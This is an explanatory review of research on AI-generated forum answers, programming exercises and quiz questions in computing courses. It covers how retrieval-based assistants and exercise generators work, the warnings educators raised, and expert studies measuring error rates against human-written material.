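# AI-generated course materials and forum answers in computing education, and the evidence on their quality

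## What is generated, how it is made, and what educators have warned about

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Computing teachers use them to answer students' questions on course forums and to write course materials such as exercises, quiz questions, explanations of code and slides. Course staff used to do both jobs themselves. A course forum is an online board, such as Ed Discussion or Piazza, where students post questions and teachers and classmates reply. "Generated material" means any forum answer or course material whose first draft came from a language model, however much a person changed it afterwards. Forum automation is older than ChatGPT, since Georgia Tech's assistant Jill Watson was already replying to students in 2016, but the newer models made it practical for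 an ordinary lecturer.

### Why large courses want it

Students in a first university programming course (CS1) ask many questions. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, counted 1,140 questions on a Python course's online platform in one semester, and students asked more in the lab. The number of questions also varies from day to day, while the number of staff stays the same all semester. In the course studied in *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), 154 students had posted 569 questions by late November, ranging from none to 27 a day, with peaks near homework and quiz deadlines. *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2025) describes an AI programming course in South Korea with 477 students, one professor and eight teaching assistants, or about sixty students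 per assistant. Wang and Singh (2025), in *Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that many questions are repeats because students fail to find the thread that already answers them, so staff type the same reply again and everyone waits longer.

Students share solutions to exercises online, and once a solution is easy to find, teachers can learn little from students' answers. In *Using Large Language Models as Tools in Introductory Programming Courses*, Roslöf and Roslöf (2026) review the literature on making such materials and name this leakage as one source of the demand for new questions. Another is that good exercises and quiz questions take time and some expertise to write.

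Computing instructors were slow to adopt generative AI at first. *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 57 of them in the summer of 2023. Half had not used a model to generate text, and 40% had not used one to generate code. A year later, *Beyond the Hype* (Prather, Leinonen and colleagues, 2024) found 27 instructors who had brought generative AI into their courses, 16 of whom used it to produce teaching material. One explained that "my teaching team is too small" for the number of students, and another said that it sped up the drafting of exam questions. By 2026, 79% of the 56 educators surveyed for *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used at least one generative AI tool to prepare their teaching, mostly for materials such as code examples and sample solutions, and far less for grading or feedback.

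These surveys asked different questions of different people, mostly volunteers reached through mailing lists and personal contacts, so their results do not show a trend. People who report using a tool may also use it rarely. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), every teacher who responded at one university had used an assistant such as ChatGPT, and generating materials was among the most common purposes, yet fewer than 23% used AI frequently for any of the teaching activities listed. Some of the time saved can also go into revising the output. Faculty in *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026) had models produce several versions of a midterm exam, for instance, and then reported extra work in refining the output and getting questions into the format their course required.

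### How a forum answer comes about

Van Mullem and colleagues reproduce a real exchange from their Python course. At 23:38 one September evening, a student wrote that their program's result was "always pretty close but not correct" and suspected a mistake in the formula. The program was supposed to compute the distance between two points on the globe. It read four coordinates in degrees and, because Python's trigonometric functions expect radians, ran lines such as `math.radians(x1)`. The formula was correct, but these lines discarded the converted values and left the coordinates in degrees. Three minutes later, a member of staff replied that the student needed to write `x1 = math.radians(x1)`.

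A current model could probably find that fault without help, but it lacks information about the course, such as what the lecturer had covered by the end of September, the slides' term for this kind of mistake, and how staff answered the same question last year. The usual way to supply this information is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant course documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

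Before anyone asks a question, staff collect lecture notes, assignment handouts and old forum threads, and software splits the longer ones into chunks. A second, smaller model converts each chunk into an embedding, which is a vector made up of a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The vectors go into a database.

When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector *q*, and the software compares *q* with every stored vector *d*. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The software keeps the few chunks with the highest scores. The system in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) keeps seven. It also uses a model to rewrite each follow-up as a question that makes sense alone,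 because a message like "and for the other two?" matches nothing in particular. Only the search uses the rewritten version. The final prompt contains the student's own words, so that the answer still reads as a reply to them.

The software assembles the prompt from standing instructions ("give hints, not full solutions"), the retrieved chunks, the conversation so far and the question. For programming questions, it also has to include the student's code. The student in the degrees example blamed the formula, and a search on that message alone would tend to fetch irrelevant pages about great-circle distance. Van Mullem and colleagues gave their models the question, the submitted code and the assignment details, and tested which other information, such as the results of failed tests, improved the answers.

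The model then writes a draft. Some systems post it at once, while others have a teacher check it, and edit it if needed, before students see it. Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2025), in *Oversight in Action*, built a forum assistant of the second kind, AIDA, for a Java course at the University of Auckland. The instructor types a command under a student's post, and AIDA lists the five closest past discussions and the five closest pieces of course material. The instructor picks the ones worth using, can add instructions (such as asking for more detail or a particular example), and requests a draft, which stays private until the instructor releases it. Qiao and colleagues give two reasons for having an instructor review drafts. First, instructors have "hidden context" that no database contains, such as what was said in a lecture. Second, people don't expect a forum to answer within seconds, so instructors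 have time to check drafts, which they wouldn't have in a live chat.

Retrieval reduces the risk of error but does not eliminate it. Wang and Singh note that an earlier forum system could still produce a wrong response when its search found no related document.

### How an exercise or a quiz question comes about

A small programming exercise consists of a statement of the task, a sample solution, and a set of tests. Students see only the statement. The tests pair inputs with the outputs a correct program should give, and the grading software runs them on each submission. All three parts have to agree. The difficulty also has to suit the class, since according to Roslöf and Roslöf, exercises that are too easy or too hard dampen motivation and teach little.

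In a 2022 experiment that Roslöf and Roslöf describe, Sarsa and colleagues gave the model one complete exercise as a pattern, a list of programming concepts to practise, and a theme such as fishing. The model then wrote the three parts in one go. Later systems split the work. One that Jacobs and colleagues built in 2025 uses a separate prompt for each part, runs the sample solution against the tests, and tries again up to five times if the solution fails. This catches a solution and tests that disagree, but not ones that share the same mistake, for example when both leave out a case that the statement mentions.

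A multiple-choice question consists of a stem (the question text), a key (the correct option) and distractors (the wrong ones). For the stem "What does `print(list(range(1, 4)))` display?", the key is `[1, 2, 3]`. A useful distractor is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, because a student who thinks that `range` includes its end point will choose it. `[7, 7, 7]` is also wrong, but no student would choose it. Writing good distractors requires knowing how beginners go wrong, which is part of why teachers find these questions slow to produce.

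A prompt usually starts from a learning objective, a statement of what a student should be able to do after a unit of teaching. According to Roslöf and Roslöf, the prompt in Doughty and colleagues' GPT-4 system combined the objective and a course description with fixed material: guidelines for writing multiple-choice questions, sample questions, and an account of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning tasks into six levels from remembering to creating. The system then wrote one question for each question type that suited the objective's level. In 2025, Shu and colleagues gave the model only the lecture notes and had it work out the objectives before writing any questions. This saves the teacher a step, but if the model misreads the notes, the mistake carries straight into the quiz.

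### The warnings

The best-known early caution comes from *The Robots are Here*, a report by a 2023 working group of fifteen computing-education researchers. They reviewed 71 papers, only five of which concerned generating teaching materials. Two of the five examined programming exercises written by models and found them novel and sensible, but warned that they might not be good enough to give directly to students. *The Robots are Here* repeated this warning and noted that all five papers expected teachers to save time. The advice was therefore to let the model draft and have a teacher check. It was based on very little evidence, and on Codex, an OpenAI model that was no longer available when the report came out. The concerns have persisted, however, and educators have continued to add to them.

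The most obvious worry is that the material is false. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is untrue or has no basis in its sources. In a programming course, it may be a claim that the student's code contains a bug that isn't there. Hellas and colleagues found models making such claims about beginners' programs in 2023, and the working group noted that a student then looks for the imaginary bug and leaves the real one alone. Wermelinger, and separately Sarsa and colleagues, worried about mistakes in explanations of code. Bull and Kharrufa added that students are unlikely to question a text that sounds authoritative and is usually right. The models have improved a great deal since, but Van Mullem and colleagues, testing much newer ones in 2026, still gave hallucination as a reason to keep a teacher involved.

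An item can also be faulty even if every sentence in it is true. Sarsa and colleagues warned of exercises that leave something unspecified, or that come with a wrong solution or inadequate tests. For example, an exercise might ask for the average of a list of numbers without saying what to do when the list is empty, while a hidden test requires 0. A student could follow the instructions exactly, fail the test, and have no way to find out why. A quiz question has a similar fault if two options are correct, such as `range(3)` and `range(0, 3)`, but the software accepts only one.

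Generated material can also be correct but unsuited to a particular course. Becker and colleagues, and Hellas and colleagues, pointed out that a model may use syntax the class has not met. For example, a student who asks about a loop may get a list comprehension, a compact Python notation that the lecturer planned to teach later. One instructor in the 2023 survey had tried generating exercises and found them little help, because the model lacked information about the order in which the course introduced its concepts. Van Mullem and colleagues add that an answer may use a different term or strategy from the teacher's. Better models do not automatically fix these problems, since the missing information is specific to the course. On the mathematics forum in autumn 2025, the instructor edited or deleted drafts that were technically correct but too complicated, or that answered a question the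 student had not meant to ask. RAG exists largely to supply this missing information, but it can do so only as far as someone has documented the course.

Teachers also complain that the models help too much. If a student asks why a recursive function never stops, a teaching assistant would ask what happens when *n* reaches zero, but the model prints the corrected function. One teacher told Prather and colleagues in 2024, "A lot of times the tools give too much help". In a 2023 study, Hellas and colleagues told their models not to include solutions, but the models frequently did so anyway. Newer models may well do better. It is also hard to decide how much help is too much. An expert wrote reference answers for Van Mullem and colleagues to score other replies against. The expert avoided full solutions on principle, but still answered a question about degrees with the line of code `x = math.radians(x)`.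 Most teachers would probably do the same, because the student had already written nearly all of the program.

Some early complaints were about shallowness. Wermelinger noticed that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, explained code line by line. Its explanations described adding one to `count`, but never mentioned that the program was counting the vowels in a word. Denny and colleagues suspected that generated resources vary less than human ones, so a class would see fewer kinds of example. Finnie-Ansley and colleagues feared that students would pick up bad habits from poorly written sample programs. The complaint about explanations was partly out of date within a year, since GPT-3, a general model rather than one specialised in code, already produced better explanations of what a program was for.

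The last group of worries is about the effects on students and teachers. Van Mullem and colleagues reason that a wrong answer from a tool with the university's name on it does more harm than one from ChatGPT, because students who stop trusting the official tool will turn to general chatbots, which have no teaching guardrails. Students may also object to being taught with AI-generated materials, as some did in 2025 over slides in a coding module at the University of Staffordshire. And teachers may lose sight of what their classes find difficult. When the University of California, Berkeley gave students an assistant that commented on their homework code, posts on the course forum fell noticeably. The drop was welcome, but the assistant's designers listed instructors' reduced view of students' struggles as a drawback. If forty students privately ask a bot about the same ambiguous sentence in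 an assignment, the instructor won't know to rewrite it. Several teachers in the 2024 interviews had likewise noticed fewer visits to office hours.

### How much evidence there was

*Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) counts warnings of this kind and grades the evidence behind them. The researchers searched three databases for work on generative AI in computing education from 2022 to July 2025. Of the 1,677 papers left after removing duplicates and retractions, they kept the 224 that discussed or demonstrated a harm in higher education. They coded the harms in each paper under six headings: cognition, metacognition (a student's ability to plan and monitor their own work), cheating and assessment, equity, social harms, and practical trouble for instructors. They also gave each paper one grade for its evidence. The lowest grade was for speculation about harms, and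 the highest was for measurement, which they interpreted broadly to include surveys and interviews as well as experiments.

This scheme does not count poor or inaccurate material separately. Such material falls under a code named "acquiring knowledge", which also covers shallow learning, such as pasting in code without reading it. Cognitive harms were the largest group, at 32.4%, and 86.2% of the studies with a cognitive harm fell under that code. The figure shows that concern about poor or inaccurate material is common, but not how common, because it combines papers about wrong answers with papers about students copying right ones.

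Bernstein and colleagues concluded that many of the harms lacked sufficient empirical support. Even the best-supported group, cognitive harms, reached only 28.2%. That figure may be too high, because each paper received a single grade based on its best-supported harm. A paper that measured over-reliance and only guessed at hallucination would count as having measured both. Social harms, including the loss of contact between people, appeared in just 19 papers.

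This literature is also hard to apply to generated course material, because most of it is about other uses of AI. General chat models account for 323 of the recorded instances of cognitive harm, while custom or specialised tools, the sort that a course might build for its forum, account for 62. A student who asks ChatGPT for a solution is in a different position from one who does an exercise that a lecturer has generated, tested and corrected. Bernstein and colleagues thought that model improvements were rapidly dealing with the harms from hallucinations and errors, and were more concerned about what happens to problem-solving when the AI gets everything right.

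*The Rest of the Robots* (Bouvier, Cipriano and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2025 working group on later computing courses, gives even less attention to materials that teachers make with AI. The group surveyed 118 instructors of courses beyond the introductory level, 56 of whom had integrated generative AI. Those 56 mostly described work for students, such as using the tools responsibly in assignments or criticising their output. Three mentioned using a model to make quizzes or distractors, all under "other". The low number reflects the survey as well as the teachers, because the working group considered the generation of learning materials too generic to be of much interest. A few respondents made use of the models' fallibility by deliberately generating faulty code for students to debug. One instructor who had not integrated generative AI objected that it "confidently generates plausible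 but incorrect solutions". The group also reviewed published courses, and the only study in that review to include teaching assistants' views, from an algorithms course, reported that they frequently corrected AI-generated materials before students could make sense of them.

Whether such material is good enough depends on what "quality" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature. It can mean correctness, such as a right answer key or a solution that passes the tests. It can mean fit with the course. It can mean value as a measurement, which for a test question consists of its difficulty (estimated from how many students get it right) and its discrimination (how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones). It can also mean an effect on what students learn. The `range` question above could be correct and match the lecture but measure nothing because the whole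 class gets it right, though it might still be worth setting as practice. Few studies look at more than one or two of these kinds of quality. *AI-Generated Slides* (2026), for example, includes ratings of the slides' quality and reports that an instructor found lecturing from them, after some editing, much like lecturing from a colleague's slides, but it did not measure learning. Expert inspection mostly tests correctness and fit, exam statistics test measurement value, and only an experiment with students can show whether they learned more.

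## Expert inspection of generated programming exercises and code explanations

The most direct way to judge a generated exercise is to have a programming teacher read it and to run its code. Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) did both with Codex in *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Their results are now out of date, but later researchers adapted their evaluation checklist.

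### Exercises from Codex

Sarsa and colleagues used two exercises as patterns, a function that determines speeding fines and a currency converter. They combined each with ten choices of theme (nine themes, such as hiking or cooking, plus no theme) and three choices of programming concepts. They generated two exercises from every combination at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 2 × 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 exercises.

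Four researchers divided a random sample of 120 of these exercises among themselves to read. They judged 75.0% sensible, meaning that the statement described a problem one could give to students. A second paper on the same exercises, *Robosourcing Educational Resources* (Denny, Sarsa and colleagues, 2022), reports that statements most often failed this test because they asked for a value that nobody could work out from the information given, such as the tax on an item with no price. The researchers classed 81.8% of the exercises as novel because Google and GitHub searches found no match, though a nonsensical statement is novel almost by definition. The sample solution matched the statement in 76.7% of the exercises.

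The results were worse when the code was run. Of the 240 exercises, 203 came with a sample solution, and 182 of those solutions ran without an error. Of the 165 exercises with both a solution and tests, only 51 had a solution that passed. The solutions usually failed because they printed the answer when the test expected the function to return it, not because their logic was wrong. A function that prints 7 displays it on the screen but returns nothing to the program that called it, so the test has no answer to check. Beginners often confuse printing and returning too. Some other tests were impossible for any correct program to pass. For example, one expected a function that picks out even numbers to return `[2, 4]` from the list `[1, 2, 3]`.

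Of the 240 exercises, 51 (about 21%) had a solution and tests that agreed. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a teacher would have needed an average of about 4.7 attempts (1/0.2125) to get a usable exercise, and about one time in eleven would have had none after ten attempts. Assuming independence is generous, because at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same output each time it receives the same prompt, so a prompt that has failed once will tend to fail again. Some of the 51 may also have had other faults, since a solution can pass its tests even when the problem statement makes little sense.

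### Explanations of code

The same researchers asked Codex for five step-by-step explanations of each of four short programs. Eighteen of the twenty explanations covered every part of the code, but only 117 of the 174 lines of explanation (67.2%) were correct. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) still cites that figure in its review of earlier work.

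Sarsa and colleagues did not count serious and small errors in Codex's code explanations separately, though the two are very different. Codex often described `speed > 100` as "less than 100", which would badly mislead a beginner. But the researchers also marked a line wrong if it explained an `elif` without a word like "otherwise". That strictness can be defended, because leaving out the word can change the meaning. In the FizzBuzz exercise, a program prints "FizzBuzz" for numbers divisible by both 3 and 5, and otherwise "Fizz" for numbers divisible by 3. Without "otherwise", a student would expect the number 15 to produce both words.

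The errors were also concentrated in certain programs. For two of the programs, every explanation contained mistakes about conditions, while all five explanations of the currency converter had no errors. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the five explanations of each program were probably very similar. The 67.2% therefore depends heavily on which four programs they chose.

Experts have looked less closely at explanations from newer models. In *ACE-TA* (2026), which describes a teaching assistant built from several AI components, three subject experts gave the explanations for ten generated quiz questions an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. They found that some explanations did not quite fit the wording of the question and some answer options relied on unstated assumptions. The paper attributes this partly to length limits, because one small model wrote several questions and explanations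 in a single pass. The models it tested on writing code did much better, producing programs with the right output for 96% to 100% of Python tasks, even the hard ones. A model that writes beginners' code this reliably probably doesn't often read `>` backwards, but this is an inference because the tests did not include line-by-line explanations.

### The run-the-tests filter

Sarsa and colleagues pointed out that software can find many of the bad exercises without a human reader. Their suggestion, which Denny and colleagues built into a proposed system where students would judge exercises drafted by a model, works like this:

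1. The model writes a statement, a sample solution and a set of tests.
2. Software runs the solution. If it crashes, the exercise fails.
3. Software gives the solution the input from each test and compares the result with the expected output. A single mismatch fails the exercise.
4. An exercise that passes goes on to a teacher or student. If it fails, the software discards it and asks for a new one, or returns the error messages to the model and asks for a repair.

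This removes solutions that print a result when they should return it, and most of the impossible tests. However, it only checks that the solution and the tests agree, not that either matches the problem statement.

An exercise at the start of Sarsa and colleagues' paper shows the problem. Students must write a `Fisherman` class that records how many of each fish someone has, with a `throw_away` method that lowers a count by one. The statement does not specify what should happen when a count reaches zero, but Codex's solution deletes the fish from the record. A student who leaves `"Trout": 0` in place has followed the statement but would fail any test that requires the trout to be gone. The statement also requires the `catch` method to return a number, but in Codex's solution it returns nothing. The filter would detect this only if a test checked the returned value.

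The solution and the tests can also share a mistake. Suppose a problem statement says children under 12 pay half price. The model's solution uses `age <= 12`, and one of its tests expects a twelve-year-old to pay half. The exercise passes because the two agree, but a student who correctly writes `age < 12` fails. The same model writes both parts, often in one go, so a misreading in one is likely to appear in the other.

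Finally, the tests may be too weak to reject wrong programs. In the 51 Codex exercises that passed, the tests ran an average of 98.0% of the lines in the sample solution, but a test can run a line without checking much about it. If the solution is `return a + b`, a single test with inputs 2 and 2 runs the whole solution but would also accept `a * b`.

*Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) addresses weak tests in human-written exercises. The paper's software, Questioner, makes small changes to a correct solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and tries random inputs until every altered version has given a wrong answer. For a function that checks whether three numbers are in increasing order, it needed 21 inputs to expose nine altered versions. However, Questioner uses the author's solution as its only standard of correctness.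 If a model wrote the solution and got it wrong, Questioner would generate thorough tests for the wrong behavior.

### GPT-4 exercises in a live course

In *Evaluating Contextually Personalized Programming Exercises Created with Generative AI*, Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2024) offered exercises generated by GPT-4 as optional practice in an open online course at Aalto University in Finland that teaches beginners to program in Dart. Students chose a theme, a concept and one of two levels of difficulty. The researchers had generated the exercises in advance, partly to screen them for offensive content and partly because so much of the code was faulty. The tests were broken in 25.0% of the exercises for the first chapter, 20.8% for the second and 92.7% for the third. The third figure was so high because the example in the prompt contained an extra space, which GPT-4 copied. The researchers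 corrected this by hand and ended up with 283 exercises.

The raters then assessed all the exercises and found 96.5% clear and the rest partly clear. They also found that 96.1% matched the theme. Only 4.9% used concepts the class had not yet met, such as a first-chapter exercise that needed an `if` statement. Difficulty was a much bigger problem, as the raters considered 39.6% of the exercises too easy for the level requested and 6.0% too difficult.

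They also called 64.0% of the exercises only superficially personalised. One opened with Ariana Grande's album sales and then asked the student to subtract one number from another. A handball exercise used its theme more deeply, since goal difference matters in handball, but its solution code was identical to that of the example in the prompt. An exercise about the drawing game Pictionary described a scoring system that the game doesn't have. Choosing a theme therefore changed the story more often than the programming problem.

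The ratings of difficulty and depth of personalisation are not very reliable. All five authors rated 33 of the exercises to compare their judgements. Agreement was 79% on clarity, but only 27% on difficulty and 18% on depth of personalisation. The rating of "too easy" in 39.6% of cases is therefore best read as "often" rather than as a precise figure.

Students were more positive than the authors. More than half strongly agreed with every statement in the questionnaires, including that the difficulty was as requested, and 12% disagreed that the description was clear. But they saw the questions about an exercise only after solving it, so the ratings exclude exercises they left unsolved. In the first chapter, 17% of the exercises that students fetched but didn't solve needed concepts they had not been taught, while none of the solved ones did.

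### Newer systems and stricter checks

Jacobs, Jaschke and colleagues (2025), in *Unlimited Practice Opportunities*, tested the version of the filter that sends errors back to the model for repair. Of the 200 Python exercises they generated, 151 (75.5%) had a solution that passed its tests on the first attempt, compared with 21% for Codex. Up to five rounds of repair raised the total to 179 (89.5%), and nearly all the successful repairs happened straight away.

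Experts then compared the exercises with their statements and judged that 185 gave enough information to solve the problem, but only 148 of those had correct tests. The filter passed 89.5% of the exercises, while just 74% were both solvable and correctly tested. Fourteen sets of tests contained wrong expected values. Eight checked requirements missing from the statement, such as what to return for an empty string. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that repair hid some of these faults. If a test checks a requirement that isn't in the statement, the model can remove the error by changing the solution to fit the test. The exercise then passes, and students have to guess the extra requirement.

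The system also had trouble combining concepts. When given one concept, it used it in 94% of exercises, but it used all the requested concepts in only 68% of exercises when given two and 40% when given three. Jacobs and colleagues had paired concepts at random, so some pairs may have been hard for anyone to fit into a short exercise.

Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate check in *Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents*. They had GPT-4o write 250 Python exercises, and two experts assessed each one. Each expert first wrote their own solution, then checked whether the tests were correct and sufficient, whether the exercise fitted the theme and required every requested concept, and whether a student could understand it. The table gives the average scores, where 1 would mean that both experts approved every exercise.

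| Checks before the experts saw the exercise | Good overall | Tests | Theme and concepts | Comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Solution must pass the tests | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Simulated tutor and students as well | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The filter that ran the tests greatly improved the tests but made no real difference to the other two qualities, as one would expect from how it works. Almost half of the exercises that passed the filter were still not good enough. Codex's 75% was for a sensible statement alone, whereas the experts behind GPT-4o's 0.29 in the top row required everything to be right, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o was worse.

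In the last row, the exercises had to pass two more checks. GPT-4o, acting as a tutor, judged whether the exercise fitted the request and wrote a new solution, which had to pass the tests. Then GPT-4o mini, a weaker model acting as a student, attempted the exercise twenty times, seeing only the statement. At least half of those attempts had to succeed. The student check is a good way to find missing information, because a solver that can't see the tests has to rely on the statement. The tutor saw the tests, so its solution was less independent than it might have been. Simply asking a model to judge each exercise worked much less well, with an overall score of 0.58.

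On average, only one to three of every ten exercises passed the extra checks, so GPT-4o needed about as many attempts as Codex, or more, though Codex had faced a much looser test. For 16% of the combinations of theme and concepts, ten attempts produced no exercise that passed. About one in eight of the exercises that did pass was still poor. However, an accepted exercise took only 1.3 minutes and cost 13 cents, while an expert spent 25 minutes writing one.

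Nguyen and colleagues also directly compared generated exercises with an expert's, which few of these studies do. Ten tutors and graduate students solved exercises without knowing their source. They found the generated ones about as comprehensible as the expert's and about as close to the requested concepts. But they solved all the generated exercises, in 6.7 minutes on average, and only 84% of the expert's, which took them 10.8 minutes. With only five exercises from each source, this is weak evidence by itself, but it matches the Aalto raters' views on difficulty.

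Cisternino, Obermüller and Fraser (2026), in *CodeOwl*, generated Parsons problems in sets of three that were meant to get harder. In a Parsons problem, students put shuffled blocks of code in order. To check the progression, the researchers scored each solution's complexity by averaging five measures, including its length and how deeply its loops and conditions are nested, each expressed in standard deviations from the mean. In 98.7% of 297 sets from GPT-4.1, the third problem was more complex than the first, but complexity rose at both steps in only 76.1%. Two of the authors rated the clarity of 60 statements at 4.65 out of 5. The eleven students who tried the exercises found that the software rejected some correct answers because it accepted only one order of the blocks, a fault that reading the statements would not reveal. For example, if a program begins by setting `total = 0` and `count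 = 0`, either line can come first.

Some of the other faults now have practical remedies. In *Automating Autograding*, Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024) used GPT-4 to produce test inputs and ran the teacher's solution to get the expected outputs. This prevents wrong expected outputs, such as `[2, 4]` for `[1, 2, 3]`, provided that the teacher's solution is right. They tried the tests on more than 25,000 student programs for 26 first-year problems. The generated tests accepted most valid programs, and for most problems they were at least as comprehensive as the instructors' tests.

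One remedy for shared mistakes comes from programming contests, where a faulty problem can ruin the competition. In *AutoCode* (2025), the model writes two solutions to each new problem, an efficient one and a "brute-force" one that tries every possibility, and software checks both against the tests. A slip in the efficient solution is unlikely to recur in the brute-force one, but both depend on the same model's reading of the problem, so a misunderstanding could survive. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found that ready-made coding agents, given only a problem statement and one reference solution, came within 1.7 percentage points of official test suites on the logic errors that those suites catch.

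Several of the failures of 2022 have therefore gone or become easy to filter out. Solutions are seldom missing, most of the code runs, and exercises nearly always fit the requested theme. The early worry that exercises would use syntax the class hasn't learned also looks manageable when the prompt lists what students know. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, experts found that 98% of exercises used nothing more advanced than the requested concepts. The remaining problems are mostly unstated requirements, tests that don't quite fit the problem statement, and exercises that are too easy. Current models may well do better on all three, since even GPT-4.1, which CodeOwl used, was old by the time the CodeOwl paper appeared. Researchers who give generated exercises to real students still check them by hand. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automatic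 check on a bank of about 500 generated Python questions, and six reviewers then verified each question that passed.

### What inspection cannot show

*A Survey Study on the State of the Art of Programming Exercise Generation* (Frankford, Höhn and colleagues, 2024) collects the usual criteria into a matrix for choosing a model. The matrix covers cost, data privacy, whether the solution runs and passes the tests, how much of the code the tests run, and whether the exercise is sensible, novel and ready to use. It omits how hard students find the exercise and what they learn from it, which an inspector can only guess.

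The disagreement at Aalto suggests that guesses about difficulty are not very good. Students' mistakes are better evidence of difficulty. In the CodeOwl trial, students tended to make more wrong moves on exercises with higher complexity scores (a rank correlation of 0.62). But the correlation is based on 24 exercises and eleven students, and in some sets students made fewer errors on the third exercise than on the second.

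Experts can also overlook a gap in a statement because they fill it in without noticing, even when a person wrote the exercise. The 26 problems that Alkafaween and colleagues used came from a real course, with statements written by instructors, and the generated tests still exposed ambiguities in some of them. Most of these studies inspected only generated exercises, so their error rates are hard to judge without knowing how many of a teacher's own exercises would have failed the same checks. In several of the studies, including those at Aalto and on CodeOwl, the raters had also built the system and knew that a model had written what they were reading.

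An exercise can pass all these checks and still teach nothing, for instance because the student has already solved the same problem about a different singer. Cisternino and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings and click records do not measure learning.

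## Expert comparison of generated and human-written quiz questions

Most studies that inspected generated exercises did not compare them with human-written ones. Doughty, Wan and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for multiple-choice questions in *A Comparative Study of AI-Generated (GPT-4) and Human-crafted MCQs*. They rated 651 Python questions written by GPT-4 and 449 written by people on the same six criteria. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, but experts have rarely repeated the comparison with newer models.

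### From learning objective to question

A teacher gives the system the course title, a short description, the list of modules and one learning objective. The system does not need lecture notes. Six small classifiers, one for each level of Bloom's taxonomy, predict the objective's cognitive level. Doughty and colleagues trained these classifiers on 21,380 objectives from university courses.

The objective's level determines which types of question the system requests. An objective about remembering or understanding gets a recall question and a fill-in-the-blank question. One about applying or analysing gets four types: a fill-in-the-blank question, a scenario where the student picks a suitable tool, a question about a program's output, and a question about finding errors in code or building on it. An objective about evaluating gets the last two of these, and one about creating gets only the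 last. If the classifiers can't assign a level, the system requests all five types.

GPT-4 writes the stem, the key and two distractors together. Under one rule in its prompt, distractors should be true statements that don't answer the stem. This is risky because if the stem is "Which statement about lists is true?", a true distractor is a second right answer. Doughty and colleagues did not test whether the rule caused any faults.

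The 651 questions cover 246 objectives from six online courses. The human-written questions came from three of the same courses.

### What the raters found

The raters judged whether each question gave enough information in clear language, had exactly one correct answer, offered distinct options, avoided giving the answer away, contained working code, and tested its objective. The generated and human-written questions did not differ significantly in clarity or in the code. The table shows where they did differ.

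| Fault | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| More than one correct option | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Answer given away | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Related to the objective, but not a suitable test of it | 12.0% | 20.5% |
| Unrelated to the objective | 4.8% | 12.0% |

Doughty and colleagues report that 81.7% of the generated questions passed every criterion, so fewer than one in five would need editing. They probably counted a question loosely related to its objective as a pass. If the 12.0% in the third row had all failed, the two rows on objectives would account for 16.8% of the questions, leaving only 1.5% that failed solely because of other faults. Yet 4.9% had several correct options, and Doughty and colleagues write that a faulty question usually had just one fault. If loosely related questions were counted as failures, the pass rate could be as low as about 70%.

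Most of the clues that gave away an answer were in the question's stem. One question asked students to fill in the name of the loop that goes through a sequence, then showed code beginning `for item in iterable:`. The options were `for`, `while` and `do`, so a student only had to copy a word from the code. A teacher would want to fix this, though it would not make any student lose marks.

The generated questions matched the learning objectives clearly better than the human-written ones. For an objective about why comments matter and how to write them, GPT-4 generated a question about why a programmer should write comments. The human-written question for the same objective was a true-or-false question about whether clean code is easy to maintain, which does not mention comments.

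The raters also had to answer each question before judging it. The students got 71.5% of the generated questions and 62.6% of the human-written ones right, while the instructors got 80.1% and 76.3% right. This suggests that the generated questions were easier, as raters also found with generated exercises. But nobody had told the raters to try hard, and the instructors were probably reading quickly, since they missed about a fifth of the questions in an introductory course.

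### Two right answers

One generated question gives students the string `s = "Hello, World!"` and asks which code produces a list of its words in reverse order without changing `s`. The options are below, with a shorter variable name.

| Option | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | `w = s.split(' ')`, then `w.reverse()` | `['World!', 'Hello,']` |
| B | `w = ''.join(reversed(s))`, then `w = w.split(' ')` | `['!dlroW', ',olleH']` |
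| C | `w = s.split(' ')[::-1]` | `['World!', 'Hello,']` |

GPT-4 marked only A as correct. C gives exactly the same list, so a student who chooses it is right but loses the mark. Doughty and colleagues describe all three options as correct, but B is wrong because it reverses the letters as well as the words. The question is still flawed, since A and C are both correct, and their mistake shows how easily experts can misread code, even in an example they chose to print.

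If a fault occurs independently in 4.9% of unreviewed GPT-4 questions, the chance that a 20-question quiz contains at least one faulty question is 1 − 0.951^20, or about 63%. For the human-written questions, with a fault rate of 1.1%, the chance is 1 − 0.989^20, or about 20%. The second figure is rough, because 1.1% of 449 is only about five questions.

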